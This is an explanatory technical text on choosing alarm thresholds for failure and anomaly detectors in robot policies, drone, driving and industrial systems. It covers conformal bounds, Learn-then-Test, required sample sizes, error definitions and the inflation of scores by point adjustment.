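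Xu and colleagues tested two ways of setting the threshold, a band and a constant value, on STAC, a score developed by Agia and colleagues. STAC is for policies that plan several actions at once, carry out the first few and then plan again, so that consecutive plans overlap. It samples many plans at each planning step, measures how much they differ from the previous step's samples on the overlapping actions, and adds up these differences from the start of the episode. The average alarm came earlier with the band in all eight simulated settings, while accuracy improved in five and fell in three. On the nut task under familiar conditions, the average detection time was 352 timesteps with the constant threshold and 119 with the band. Successful attempts took 151 timesteps on average, so the average alarm with the constant threshold came long after a successful attempt would usually have ended.

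The delay arises because a running total keeps growing for as long as the episode lasts, and failed episodes usually last until the time limit. Römer and colleagues concluded that running totals identify failures mainly by their length. *SAFE* makes the same point about a simulated benchmark in which successful episodes stop early and failed ones run to the limit, so a detector that only counted timesteps would separate them perfectly. Such a detector could also satisfy the conformal bound, but it would raise its alarm too late to prevent any failure. *SAFE* therefore cuts all episodes of a task on that benchmark to the same length before computing AUROC.

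A band works less well if normal episodes differ in their timing. A robot that grasps an object on its second attempt reaches every later stage late, so its score may be normal for the stage but high for the timestep. Römer and colleagues suggest that a constant threshold may be better for such tasks. They also note that a band needs enough clean episodes at every timestep, which becomes a problem near the end if many episodes finish early.

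### Measured false alarms

The bound applies to new episodes of the same kind as the calibration episodes, so the choice of calibration episodes matters. Agia and colleagues tried calibrating on the human demonstrations used to train the policy, which would have avoided collecting new data, but the FPR rose sharply. They attribute this to the policy drifting into states that the demonstrators had not visited. They therefore calibrated on the policy's own successful episodes and removed those with unacceptable behavior, such as jitter or damage to the lids of a box. This makes the detector more sensitive to bad behavior. But in the test they counted every completed task as a success, so some test successes may have been of a kind excluded from calibration and, strictly speaking, not covered by the bound.

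Their full detector, Sentinel, combines STAC with a vision-language model that judges from video whether the robot is making progress. Sentinel raises an alarm if either part does. The proof is especially simple for STAC because the disagreements are never negative, so the running total never falls and its final value is also its maximum. They calibrated STAC at the 95th percentile with 50 episodes per simulated task.

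FIPER, the detector of Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only if two scores are high at the same timestep. The first measures how unfamiliar the observations are. One network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to copy its output on normal data, so the gap between their outputs tends to grow on unfamiliar inputs. The second score is the entropy of a batch of sampled action plans, which is high when the plans are scattered over many positions. A false alarm from FIPER requires a false alarm from each score, so the combination can't have a higher FPR than either score alone. If an alarm from either score were enough, as in Sentinel, limiting each score's FPR to 5% would guarantee only that the combined FPR is at most 10%.

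| Detector and test | Target FPR | Measured FPR | Measured TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, closing a box | 5% | 6% | 99% |
| STAC, covering an object | 5% | 7% | 12% |
| Sentinel, closing a box | none for the combination | 13% | 100% |
| Sentinel, covering an object | none for the combination | 11% | 88% |
| FIPER, constant threshold | 1–10% | 13% | 59% |
| FIPER, functional band | 1–10% | 16% | 72% |
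| FIPER, mean plus standard deviations | 1–10% | 35% | 91% |

All rates in the table are per episode, and the FIPER rows are averages over five tasks, two of them on real robots. STAC's FPR is slightly above its target, but an unlucky calibration could easily produce an excess that small. Adding the vision-language model roughly doubled the FPR on the first task and helped the detector catch many more failures on the second. On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised a false alarm on one of ten successes.

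FIPER exceeded its targets, which average 5.5%, by a much wider margin. Römer and colleagues attribute this to their test conditions, many of which included changed objects or starting positions that the guarantee doesn't cover. They also set the threshold using the same episodes that trained the network that measures unfamiliarity, which tends to make the threshold too low, as the first section explained. They acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate episodes, and suggest that separating the two sets and collecting more episodes might help.

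The main FIPER result, a TPR of 92% over the five tasks, comes from the version with the most false alarms. That version computes a mean and a standard deviation separately at each timestep and assumes a normal distribution, so the conformal guarantee doesn't apply. It raised alarms earlier, at 30% of the maximum episode length on average, compared with 45% for the constant threshold and 47% for the band. Computing the threshold required no failures, but Römer and colleagues used failures to choose the type of threshold and the length of the averaging window. They based both choices on results across the test tasks, using a measure that rewards early detection.

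*SAFE* trains its probe on both failures and successes, but sets its threshold from successes alone, with a functional band. On the simulated LIBERO benchmark, it had 140 episodes from familiar tasks for calibration, of which roughly 75 to 120 would have been successes at the policies' average success rates. On unfamiliar tasks, the FPR was close to its target on two of five benchmarks and too high on the other three. The simpler of the two *SAFE* probes had an average AUROC of 0.78 on unfamiliar simulated tasks, against 0.74 for the best alternative method. On a real robot, its AUROC was 0.64 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.87 on familiar ones.

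With a target FPR of 15%, the same probe flagged 40% of one policy's failures after only one timestep. The robot could hardly have done anything wrong by then, so the probe was probably responding to a difficult task or starting position. Such an early warning could be useful, but it predicts failure rather than detecting an error.

Xu and colleagues tested nine scores, including STAC. Their new score uses a model that learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a known distribution. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce unusually large noise, and the score is the squared size of that noise. Xu and colleagues summarize their results by averaging the TPR and the true negative rate (one minus the FPR). For the best score in each setting, this average was about 75% in simulation and 74% on real robots. An average of 75% could come from an FPR of 5% and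 a TPR of 55%, or from an FPR of 30% and a TPR of 80%.

### A detector that never raises an alarm

The main objection to this approach is that a bound on the FPR doesn't limit the number of misses. A detector that never raises an alarm has an FPR of zero and satisfies every bound. A detector that raises an alarm at random in 5% of episodes, regardless of what the robot does, satisfies a 5% bound. The rank proof can't be used to distinguish these detectors from a good one, because it uses only normal episodes.

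For the two STAC rows in the table, Agia and colleagues used the same score, percentile and number of calibration episodes, and the FPRs were almost equal. But STAC caught 99% of failures on the task of closing a box and 12% on the task of covering an object. The box policy failed erratically, with plans that contradicted one another. The cover policy usually put the cover in the wrong place with consistent plans, so STAC's score stayed low. The calibration episodes could not have revealed this difference because they contained no failures.

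Agia and colleagues also argue that a low FPR makes any warning likely to indicate a real failure. This was true in their box-closing test, where a third of the episodes failed and about 89% of STAC's alarms were correct. In the lander fleet, where 2% of flights are faulty, only about 25% of the alarms from a detector with the same error rates would be correct.

Supporters of this approach can reply that the bound is meant to fix the FPR, not to show that a detector is useful. Researchers can then compare detectors by their TPR on whatever test failures they have. Those failures don't affect the threshold, so an unrepresentative set can distort the reported TPR but not the FPR.

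Setting the threshold without examples of failure may also reduce performance only a little. Rolland and colleagues tracked objects in camera images and scored how far the objects' paths departed from those in demonstrations. They measured performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if alarms match the true labels perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Choosing the best threshold in hindsight gave a coefficient of 0.75 on one dataset and 0.72 on another, while setting it from normal episodes alone gave 0.68 and 0.64.

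The engineer still has to choose the target FPR, and that choice determines how many failures the detector misses. For one of their scores on the nut task, Xu and colleagues reported a weighted accuracy of 0.62 at a target of 1% and 0.76 at a target of 20%. If the actual FPR matched the target, as it should have with 629 episodes used to set the width of the band, the TPR was about 58% at the lower target and 76% at the higher one. The higher target would then catch 18 more of every hundred failures but raise 19 more false alarms in every hundred normal episodes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm missed failures and false alarms do. An engineer with no recorded failures can't know how many more failures a higher target would catch. Agia and colleagues note that a guarantee on detecting failures would require failed episodes for calibration as well as successful ones.

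## Setting the threshold with known failures

A missed failure often does more harm than a false alarm. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, prioritize limiting misses because an unnecessary warning may only annoy a driver, while the lack of one can lead to a crash. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, apply the same reasoning to robots that could injure someone or break costly equipment.

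Estimating the miss rate requires the detector's scores on some failures. On the task where STAC caught only 12% of failures, ten recorded failures would have been enough to reveal the low detection rate, because a detector that weak has less than a 1% chance of catching five or more out of ten.

### F1, expected cost and a target miss rate

A common rule is to choose the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data. In terms of counts, this harmonic mean of precision and recall is

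F1 = 2 × (faults caught) / (alarms + faults).

The lander detector in the first section caught 18 of 20 faults with 67 alarms, so its F1 was 36/87, or 0.41.

*From Patterns to Threats* (Ogunsusi, 2023) applied this rule to industrial control. There was no learned controller, but the threshold problem is the same. The data were 2.2 million network traffic records from a test site with sensors and industrial devices, and 27% came from attacks. The detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Ogunsusi trained it on normal records only and used the rebuilding error as the anomaly score. Ogunsusi repeated the training from five random seeds, each time choosing the threshold with the best F1 on 332,880 validation records. On separate test records, the average F1 was 0.83, with a precision of 96%, a recall of 73% and an FPR of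 1.1%.

The detector therefore missed about a quarter of the attacks. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a missed attack is, and the F1 rule implicitly weights misses against false alarms. Suppose the engineer lowers the threshold just enough to flag one more record, which has a probability p of being an attack. The numerator of F1 grows by 2p on average and the denominator grows by 1, so F1 improves only if 2p is greater than the current F1. At an F1 of 0.83, the rule flags records with a probability above about 0.42, the same cutoff an engineer would choose if a miss were 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. For a poor detector with a best F1 of 0.2, the cutoff is 0.1, which treats a miss as nine times as bad. It is hard to see why how bad a miss is, relative to a false alarm, should depend on the quality of the detector.

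F1 also depends on the base rate. If only 2% of Ogunsusi's records had been attacks, the same error rates would have given a precision of 57% and an F1 of 0.64.

An engineer who can put a price on each error can minimize the expected cost per episode instead:

cost = π × FNR × (cost of a miss) + (1 − π) × FPR × (cost of a false alarm),

where π is again the base rate. In 1,000 lander flights with 20 faults, a threshold with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% leads to 2 misses and 49 false alarms. Suppose a higher threshold has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 1%, which means 6 misses and about 10 false alarms. The lower threshold prevents 4 misses at the price of 39 extra false alarms, so it is better if a miss costs more than about ten false alarms. *EqC*'s rule, the largest TPR minus FPR, is a special case. It minimizes cost only if a miss is (1 − π)/π times as costly as a false alarm, which is 49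 times for this fleet.

A detector can also be trained to treat some errors as worse than others. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) trained failure predictors for a drone and a robot arm with a weight on each kind of error, such as 0.7 for a miss and 0.3 for a false alarm. Without weights, a predictor that minimizes the total number of errors can be poor even with unlimited data. In the lander fleet, for example, a predictor that never raises an alarm is right 98% of the time but misses every failure.

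People often can't agree on how bad a crash would be. In that case, the engineer can choose a tolerable miss rate, such as 5%, and lower the threshold until the detector catches 95% of the recorded failures. Researchers compute FPR at 95% TPR in the same way, but here the failures used to set the threshold must be different from those in the final test.

### Why the best threshold looks too good

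Suppose an engineer has five failed and five successful episodes, and the anomaly score comes from a random number generator. From the highest score to the lowest, the episodes might come out in this order (F for failure, S for success):

F F S F S S F S F S.

A threshold just below the fourth-highest score catches three of the five failures and raises one false alarm. It classifies seven of the ten episodes correctly, with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 20%. On new episodes, this threshold would flag failures and successes at equal rates, because the score is unrelated to whether an episode fails.

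This order isn't unusual. Five failures and five successes can be arranged in 252 ways, and in 120 of them some threshold gives a TPR at least 40 points above the FPR. Averaged over all 252, the best threshold gives a gap of 31 points. For a random score, the best threshold's average gap falls to 12 points with 50 episodes of each kind and 4 points with 500. The optimism from choosing the best threshold therefore matters most in robot experiments with a few dozen rollouts.

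F1 can also mislead. Flagging all ten episodes gives an F1 of 10/15, or 0.67, so even a useless score has a best F1 of at least 0.67 on a balanced test set. In the order above, the best F1 is 0.71, from flagging nine of the ten episodes. Authors who report F1 should therefore also report the F1 for flagging every episode, which would be 0.43 for Ogunsusi's data.

Some papers report results at the threshold that did best on the test cases. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) compares six detectors of harmful errors in a self-driving car's forecasts of other road users. For each detector, it reports results at the threshold with the largest TPR minus FPR on the labelled test cases, which is the point on the ROC curve farthest from the diagonal. The paper's own detector had an FPR of 8.4% and an FNR of 7.9%. Choosing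 the threshold on the same test cases makes these rates optimistic, though probably only slightly, since there were about 90 harmful errors among 2,568 cases.

Using separate calibration and test sets avoids the problem. When there are too few failures to split, it helps to have a method that uses the same episodes both to choose a threshold and to bound its miss rate.

### A conformal bound on misses

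Luo and colleagues turned the conformal threshold around so that it bounds misses instead of false alarms. In the terms used so far, the engineer records m failed episodes and notes the highest score that each reached before the failure happened. The engineer sorts these scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold just below the one with rank

j = ⌊e(m + 1)⌋,

where e is the tolerable miss rate and the brackets mean rounding down. If a new failure is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the rank proof from the previous section gives a miss probability of j/(m + 1), which is at most e. A target of 5% needs at least 19 failures, and with exactly 19 the threshold sits just below the lowest failure score.

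Luo and colleagues recommend a somewhat larger number, about 30 for a 5% target, to keep false alarms down. They also prove that, with m failures, any warning rule that uses only the order of the scores and guarantees a miss rate of e must have an FPR of at least 1 − (m + 1)e. With ten failures and a 5% target, the FPR is at least 45%, however good the score is.

The first experiment tested the method on recorded driving. A network forecast the paths of nearby vehicles, and the system had to warn the driver before another vehicle came too close. Each 20- or 25-second scene supplied only one trajectory, because trajectories within a scene are correlated. With 50 to 70 dangerous examples from one dataset, the miss rate stayed within its bound over 100 random splits, and the false positive rate (FPR) was well below 1%. In the second experiment, the system had to predict failed grasps by a simulated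 robot gripper. With a target miss rate of 5%, the measured miss rate was 5% and the FPR was 11%. With a target of 10%, the measured miss rate was 10% and the FPR was 4%.

When Luo and colleagues replaced the grasp score with random numbers, the miss rate still met its bound, but the FPR rose to between 90% and 95%. Neither a bound on misses nor a bound on false alarms shows that a detector is useful. But when the threshold comes from known failures, a bad score causes many false alarms, which an engineer can observe on normal episodes before deployment. If the threshold comes from normal episodes alone, the result is missed failures, which may go unnoticed until something breaks.

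Like the guarantee for false alarms, this one holds only on average over calibrations. With 19 failures and a 5% target, 38% of calibrations give a miss rate above 5%, and one in twenty gives a rate above 14.6%. Luo and colleagues think such a guarantee is better suited to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one imminent collision, than to a company whose many vehicles could all miss warnings together. The company's vehicles may also all share a threshold from one unlucky calibration.

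### Learn-then-Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that can limit misses and false alarms at once, with a stated confidence that the chosen threshold meets both limits. It runs a hypothesis test on each candidate threshold. For example, an engineer might accept a miss rate of at most 20%, an FPR of at most 10%, and a 10% risk that the procedure approves a threshold that breaks either limit.

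The engineer chooses candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration episodes, then counts the misses and false alarms that each threshold produces on those episodes. For each type of error, a binomial test gives the p-value, which is the probability of seeing that few errors or fewer if the true rate were exactly at the limit. For example, if a detector missed 20% of all failures, the probability of three or fewer misses in 50 failures would be 0.0057. A p-value this small is evidence that the true miss rate is below 20%. A threshold has to satisfy both limits, so it is judged by the larger of its two p-values.

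Testing more thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by the number of thresholds tested. With a permitted risk of 0.10 and five thresholds, each needs a p-value of at most 0.10/5, or 0.02. The table shows made-up results for 50 failed and 100 successful episodes.

| Threshold | Misses in 50 failures | False alarms in 100 successes | p-value for misses | p-value for false alarms | Passes? |
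|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.0002 | 0.80 | No |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 0.0013 | 0.21 | No |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.0057 | 0.0078 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.0185 | 0.0019 | Yes |
| 7 | 9 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.0003 | No |

Thresholds 4 and 7 fail even though their observed error rates are within the limits. A detector with a true FPR of 10% would quite often raise only seven false alarms in 100 successes, and one with a true miss rate of 20% would often miss only nine failures in 50. The engineer may choose either 5 or 6, even on the basis of the same episodes, because the 10% risk covers all the thresholds that pass. The engineer therefore doesn't need a second set of failures to avoid optimism.

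The Bonferroni correction is needlessly strict with hundreds of candidate thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing takes the thresholds in an order chosen beforehand, tests each at the full 10% level, and stops at the first one that fails. To approve a bad threshold, the procedure has to pass the first bad one in the sequence, and the probability of that is at most 10%. The order can determine whether any threshold is approved. In the table, a sequence that began with 5 and 6 would approve both, while one that began with 3 would stop there and approve nothing. Engineers who don't know where the good thresholds are can start from several points and divide the permitted risk among them.

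If no threshold passes, the method returns none. With ten failures and a 20% limit, no detector can pass, because even one that caught all ten would have a p-value of 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107. When the method returns no threshold, the detector may be too weak or the engineer may have too few episodes, and the engineer can usually tell which from the error counts. Podolinsky and colleagues used the method on a robot policy with 92 to 120 calibration failures per run and got no threshold in 4 to 7 of their 14 runs, depending on the target.

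The method isn't necessarily overcautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on an image classifier with two error limits, one of which capped the share of normal images wrongly flagged as anomalous. They allowed a 10% risk of breaking either limit, and one version of the procedure broke a limit in 10% of 1,000 random splits.

### How many failures a bound needs

The binomial test also shows how little a few failures can establish. Suppose a detector with a threshold fixed in advance catches all of n failures. If its true miss rate were r, the probability of this would be (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for r gives the highest miss rate that the result can't rule out with 95% confidence:

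r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Sentinel caught all ten failures of the chair-pushing robot, which puts the upper bound on its miss rate at 26%, so it could still miss a quarter of such failures. To lower the bound to 5%, a detector has to catch 59 out of 59 failures. An equally confident 5% bound on the FPR requires the same number of normal episodes.

| Bound on the miss rate (95% confidence) | Failures needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
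|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The table assumes a single threshold. With 100 candidate thresholds and a Bonferroni correction, the 5% bound needs 149 failures even if the detector misses none. In a fleet where 2% of flights are faulty, collecting 59 faults takes about 2,950 flights on average. The more reliable the controller, the more flights it takes to collect enough failures, unless the engineers cause them on purpose.

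Luo and colleagues argue that high-confidence bounds on a miss rate e need a number of failures proportional to 1/e², compared with 1/e for their conformal method. For a 5% miss rate and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 600 failures. This overstates the difference because the formula uses Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for as much random variation as an event with a probability of one half would show. Rare misses vary much less. The exact binomial test needs 59 failures if the detector catches them all, about three times the conformal minimum of 19.

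Farid, Snyder and colleagues used another kind of high-confidence bound, from a theory called PAC-Bayes, which lets the same data train the predictor and bound its errors. In its unweighted form, the expected error rate is at most the training error plus

√[(D + ln(2√N/d)) / 2N],

where N is the number of training environments, d is the risk that the bound fails, and D measures how far training has moved the predictor from a starting point chosen in advance. With 1,000 environments and a 5% risk, the penalty is 6 percentage points even if D is zero, and learning anything useful makes D larger. The approach saves the engineer from setting episodes aside, but it needs many of them.

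### How many alarms are real

Limits on both errors also give a limit on precision, as Podolinsky and colleagues point out. Dividing the top and bottom of the precision formula by π × TPR gives

precision = 1 / (1 + (1 − π)/π × FPR/TPR).

Precision falls as FPR rises and rises as TPR rises, so the worst case permitted by the two limits is the highest FPR together with the lowest TPR. If the TPR is at least b and the FPR is at most a, then

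precision ≥ πb / (πb + (1 − π)a).

For a robot that fails in 20% of its episodes, with a TPR of at least 80% and an FPR of at most 10%, the bound is

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16/0.24 = 67%.

An operator can then expect at least two alarms in three to be real. A threshold set from normal episodes can't provide such a figure, because without a lower limit on the TPR, both b and the bound are zero.

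The calculation needs a base rate, but a cautious guess is enough. The bound rises with π, so any guess at or below the true base rate gives a valid bound, while an overestimate may not. If the robot in the example improved until it failed in only 2% of episodes, the same two limits would guarantee a precision of only 14%. To guarantee that half the alarms are real at that base rate, the lower limit on the TPR has to be at least 49 times the upper limit on the FPR. If the lower limit on the TPR were 80%, the upper limit on the FPR could be at most 1.6%.

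### Bounds without labelled failures

Since failures are scarce, some researchers have looked for ways to bound a detector's misses without labelled failures. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, studied classifiers given objects of kinds absent from their training data, such as a new insect species. They use a clean dataset and an unlabelled one that contains some anomalies, and they assume that the user knows the share of anomalies in the second.

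The idea carries over to flights. If a share q of the mixed flights is faulty, then the mixed scores are a blend of normal and faulty scores in known proportions, and subtraction recovers the faulty part. For any threshold,

miss rate = (M − (1 − q)C) / q,

where M and C are the shares of mixed and clean flights that score below the threshold. Suppose 10% of the mixed flights are faulty, and 85% of mixed flights and 93% of clean ones score below some threshold. The estimated miss rate is (0.85 − 0.9 × 0.93)/0.1, or 13%.

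Dividing by q magnifies every error. If the measured share of mixed flights were 86% instead of 85%, the estimate would jump from 13% to 23%. The number of episodes required therefore grows roughly as 1/q². For a 10% share of faults, a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, the theorem of Liu and colleagues requires about 315,000 episodes in each dataset. Their experiments suggest that far fewer would be enough in practice, but with small samples and few anomalies the detection rate often fell short of its target. Overestimating the share of faults is safe for the miss rate but increases false alarms. In their tests, overestimating it by up to one percentage point raised the detection rate by 1 to 5 points and the FPR by 1 to 34 points.

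Farid, Veer and colleagues used no calibration data. Their detector draws M forecasts of how traffic will move and computes a cost for each that rises with the danger to the car. It raises an alarm if the cost that actually occurs is at least as high as all but a few of the forecast costs. They define an anomaly as a cost in the top 5% of what the forecasting network predicts. The number of forecast costs in that top 5% follows a binomial distribution, so they can calculate bounds on both error rates in advance. The two bounds add up to 100%, so a 5% bound on misses comes with a 95% bound on false alarms. They attribute this to their analysis rather than to the detector, which did much better in practice.

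Farid, Veer and colleagues found a more serious problem when they compared the alarms with labels that people had assigned by looking at plots of the traffic. With the bound on misses set at 5%, the detector missed 13.9% of the errors that people considered harmful, at an FPR of 4.2%. The mathematics was correct, but the bound applied only to costs in the top 5% of the forecasts, and people considered a broader range of errors harmful. The best threshold in hindsight corresponded to roughly the top 35%. They suggest using a small dataset to choose this percentage, which would again require labelled failures.

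### Failures that don't resemble the recorded ones

The main objection to using known failures is that future ones may be different. Every bound on misses in this section assumes that future failures come from the same source as the recorded ones, or are at least exchangeable with them. Engineers often get their failures by staging them, simulating them or running an early version of the policy, and these failures may not resemble the ones that occur in service. On the lunar lander, for example, an engineer who had recorded only strong faults could prove a very low miss rate and still miss many weak faults.

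Luo and colleagues show that their bound still holds if failures become more or less frequent, because it uses only the failures, but it can fail if the mix of failure types changes. Suppose that 90 of 100 recorded failures on the nut task are dropped nuts and 10 are tilted nuts, and that the detector catches all the dropped nuts and none of the tilted ones. Its miss rate is 10%. If a better gripper later prevents most of the drops, so that half the remaining failures are tilted nuts, the miss rate rises to 50% with the same detector and threshold. A separate bound for each type would still hold after such a change, provided that failures of each type still look the same. For a conformal target of 5%, this would take at least 19 recorded failures of each type, and the detector would have to use the lowest of the resulting thresholds for all types.

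Supporters can reply that an engineer who sets the threshold from normal episodes still relies on the assumption. Anyone who depends on a detector for safety expects it to catch some share of failures, and it won't catch more of them because that share is left unstated. With a stated bound, other people at least know what to check, such as whether last month's failures resemble those used for calibration. Luo and colleagues add that their method needs so few failures that engineers can feasibly collect new ones when conditions change.

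This reply is convincing for failures that recur, such as dropped objects in a warehouse, where the robot keeps producing new examples. It is much weaker for rare accidents, and it fails if someone is trying to evade the detector. Liu and colleagues say that a guarantee of their kind makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose anomalies unlike any in the data. Readers may also take "misses at most 5% of failures, with 95% confidence" to cover faults that nobody has seen. The recorded failures can support a narrower claim, such as "misses at most 5% of dropped grasps by this gripper".

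## What counts as a false alarm or a missed anomaly

Error rates depend on which alarms count as false and which anomalies count as missed, and researchers define these differently. The same detector with the same threshold can look excellent or useless depending on how they label episodes, whether they count timesteps or episodes, which normal data they use for comparison, and how they treat late alarms.

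### Unfamiliar input or failed task

Suppose a robot has to put a bowl on a plate, and someone has left a pan on the table. No pan appeared in the training data, but the robot still places the bowl correctly. If a detector raises an alarm because of the pan, researchers who define anomalies as unfamiliar input will count the alarm as a correct detection, while those who define them as failed tasks will count it as a false alarm.

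Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, ran a test much like this. They recorded 152 attempts at three tasks on a real robot arm, all with new objects in the background, and 85 succeeded. Two of the scores they compared, the noise score from FAIL-Detect and the score from FIPER in which one network copies another, measure how unfamiliar the input is. Their own score compares the policy with a second, separately trained copy and is high when the two disagree about how to move. They set each threshold at the 90th percentile of the highest scores from ten successful episodes per task, recorded without the new objects.

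| Score | All attempts flagged | Failures flagged | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise score | about 68% | 90% | 51% |
| Copied-network score | about 77% | 98% | 60% |
| Disagreement between policies | about 34% | 60% | 13% |

The scene was unfamiliar in all 152 attempts. If an anomaly is defined as unfamiliar input, no alarm is false, and the disagreement score is the worst of the three because it misses about two thirds of the anomalies. If an anomaly is defined as a failure, the two unfamiliarity scores interrupt at least half of the attempts that would have succeeded. The disagreement score interrupts about one in eight of those attempts but misses 40% of the failures.

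Policies also fail on familiar input. In a simulated pushing task with no change from training, the policy failed 80% of the time. The two unfamiliarity scores flagged only about 15% and 19% of those failures, and nearly as large a share of the successes. Römer and colleagues associate failures with unfamiliar input and uncertain actions occurring together, so FIPER adds a measure of action uncertainty to its unfamiliarity score.

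*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) examines the same disagreement for a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network receives images from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A simple formula turns these estimates into steering. For a grid of positions and headings, Gupta and colleagues computed whether the controller would steer the aircraft off the runway within 8 seconds, and labelled an image unsafe if it came from a position and heading where this would happen. They compared this label with two that depend only on the network. One marks an image as anomalous if the network's estimate is far from the truth. The other marks an image as anomalous if five versions of the network, trained from different starting weights, disagree on it.

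Both alternatives raised false alarms and missed anomalies. In some states the estimate was well off but the aircraft stayed on the runway, while in others a small error grew until the aircraft left it. Changing the size of error that counts as anomalous didn't solve the problem. The five networks sometimes gave similar wrong estimates, and sometimes gave different estimates where the aircraft was safe. Gupta and colleagues show these results on maps of the states but give no error rates for either alternative, so it is hard to tell how much worse the two are.

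They then trained a classifier on 240,000 images labelled by whether the aircraft would leave the runway. At a new time of day and at two new airports, it caught 90–97% of unsafe images. It flagged one view of the runway by day but not at night, when the runway lights helped the steering network find the aircraft's position. Unfamiliarity alone gives no basis for that distinction. However, the classifier did poorly on yellow lines that confused the steering network, a hazard missing from its training images. Detectors trained on failures share this weakness with thresholds set from failures.

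One reason to use the unfamiliar-input label is that whether a fault causes harm depends partly on luck. A lander that touches down safely with a dead sensor still needs repair and may crash next time. Researchers can also apply this label exactly when they plant the fault themselves. Five of the nine faults in the LunarLander benchmark exist only in the recording and can't affect the landing, so under a failure label nearly every alarm on them would count as false.

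The unfamiliar-input label therefore suits a detector that sends equipment for inspection or selects data for retraining, while the failure label suits one that interrupts work. If people disagree about whether a detector's alarms justify interrupting work, they can let the flagged episodes run to the end and count the failures. In the robot test, 44% of all attempts failed, compared with about 57% of those flagged by each of the two unfamiliarity scores and 78% of those flagged by the disagreement score.

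### Timesteps and episodes

Suppose an engineer sets a threshold so that 5% of normal timesteps set off an alarm. A clean flight of 500 timesteps would then have 25 false alarms on average. If the timesteps were independent, the probability of no alarms in the flight would be 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 140 billion, so the FPR per episode would be practically 100%. Under the same assumption, the FPR per timestep would have to be about 0.01% for only 5% of clean flights to have an alarm.

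Real scores are far from independent across timesteps. A score averaged over the last 20 timesteps changes slowly, and a rough descent can keep it high for a while. A running total of non-negative scores can't fall back below a constant threshold after crossing it. Alarmed timesteps therefore cluster, so more flights have none. If they come in runs of 25 that begin at random moments, the average flight has one run, and about 63% of flights have at least one. With runs of 100, about 22% do. If each flight's score is either high throughout or low throughout, 5% of flights set off an alarm. The share can't be lower, because even when every timestep in a flight is alarmed, it takes 5% of flights to make up 5% of all timesteps.

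A detector with an FPR of 5% per timestep can have almost any FPR per episode from 5% upwards. Engineers can measure the FPR per episode as the share of clean episodes with at least one alarm, or control it directly by setting the threshold from the highest score in each clean episode.

The choice of unit has the opposite effect on misses. The faulty part of a lander flight has 334 timesteps. If one alarm anywhere in that part counts as a detection, a detector that flags 5% of timesteps at random will catch practically every fault, but if each timestep is scored separately, it will catch only 5% of the faulty timesteps.

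The better unit depends on what an alarm does. In the taxiing study, each flagged image slows the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second, and the normal controller takes over again as soon as an image looks safe. At a speed of 5 metres per second, a single false alarm hardly matters, so a rate per image is a suitable measure. If an alarm stops the robot and calls an operator, the first false alarm does all the harm, and the rate should be per episode. For a machine that runs all day without separate episodes, false alarms per hour would be more useful than either.

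### Point adjustment

Combining the two units in one score can make a useless detector look nearly perfect. Researchers who look for anomalies in time series, such as server logs or sensor readings, did this for years with a rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any timestep in an unbroken stretch of anomalous ones, the rule counts the whole stretch as detected, but false alarms still count one timestep at a time. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) traces the rule to 2018 and explains that the reason for it is that one alert during an anomaly may be enough for someone to react. In the paper's worked example, point adjustment raises a detector's F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

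Point adjustment can give a random detector a nearly perfect F1. On a flight with 334 faulty timesteps and 166 normal ones, the random detector above flags about 17 faulty timesteps and 8 normal ones, and its F1 is 0.09. Point adjustment counts all 334 faulty timesteps as detected, which raises F1 to 0.99. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) derives this inflation from the definitions of precision and recall. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that Kim and colleagues found it on real benchmarks in 2022, where random scores had the highest adjusted F1 on most benchmarks, ahead of the best published methods, but the lowest F1 when each timestep was counted separately.

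One replacement for point adjustment, proposed by Kim and colleagues, credits the whole stretch only if the detector flagged at least K% of it. At K = 0 this is the same as point adjustment, and at K = 100 it changes nothing, because it adjusts only stretches that the detector has already flagged completely. At K = 20 the random detector would almost never get credit for the whole stretch, since it flags about 5% of it. *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) avoids choosing K by computing F1 for many values of K and reporting the area under the resulting curve.

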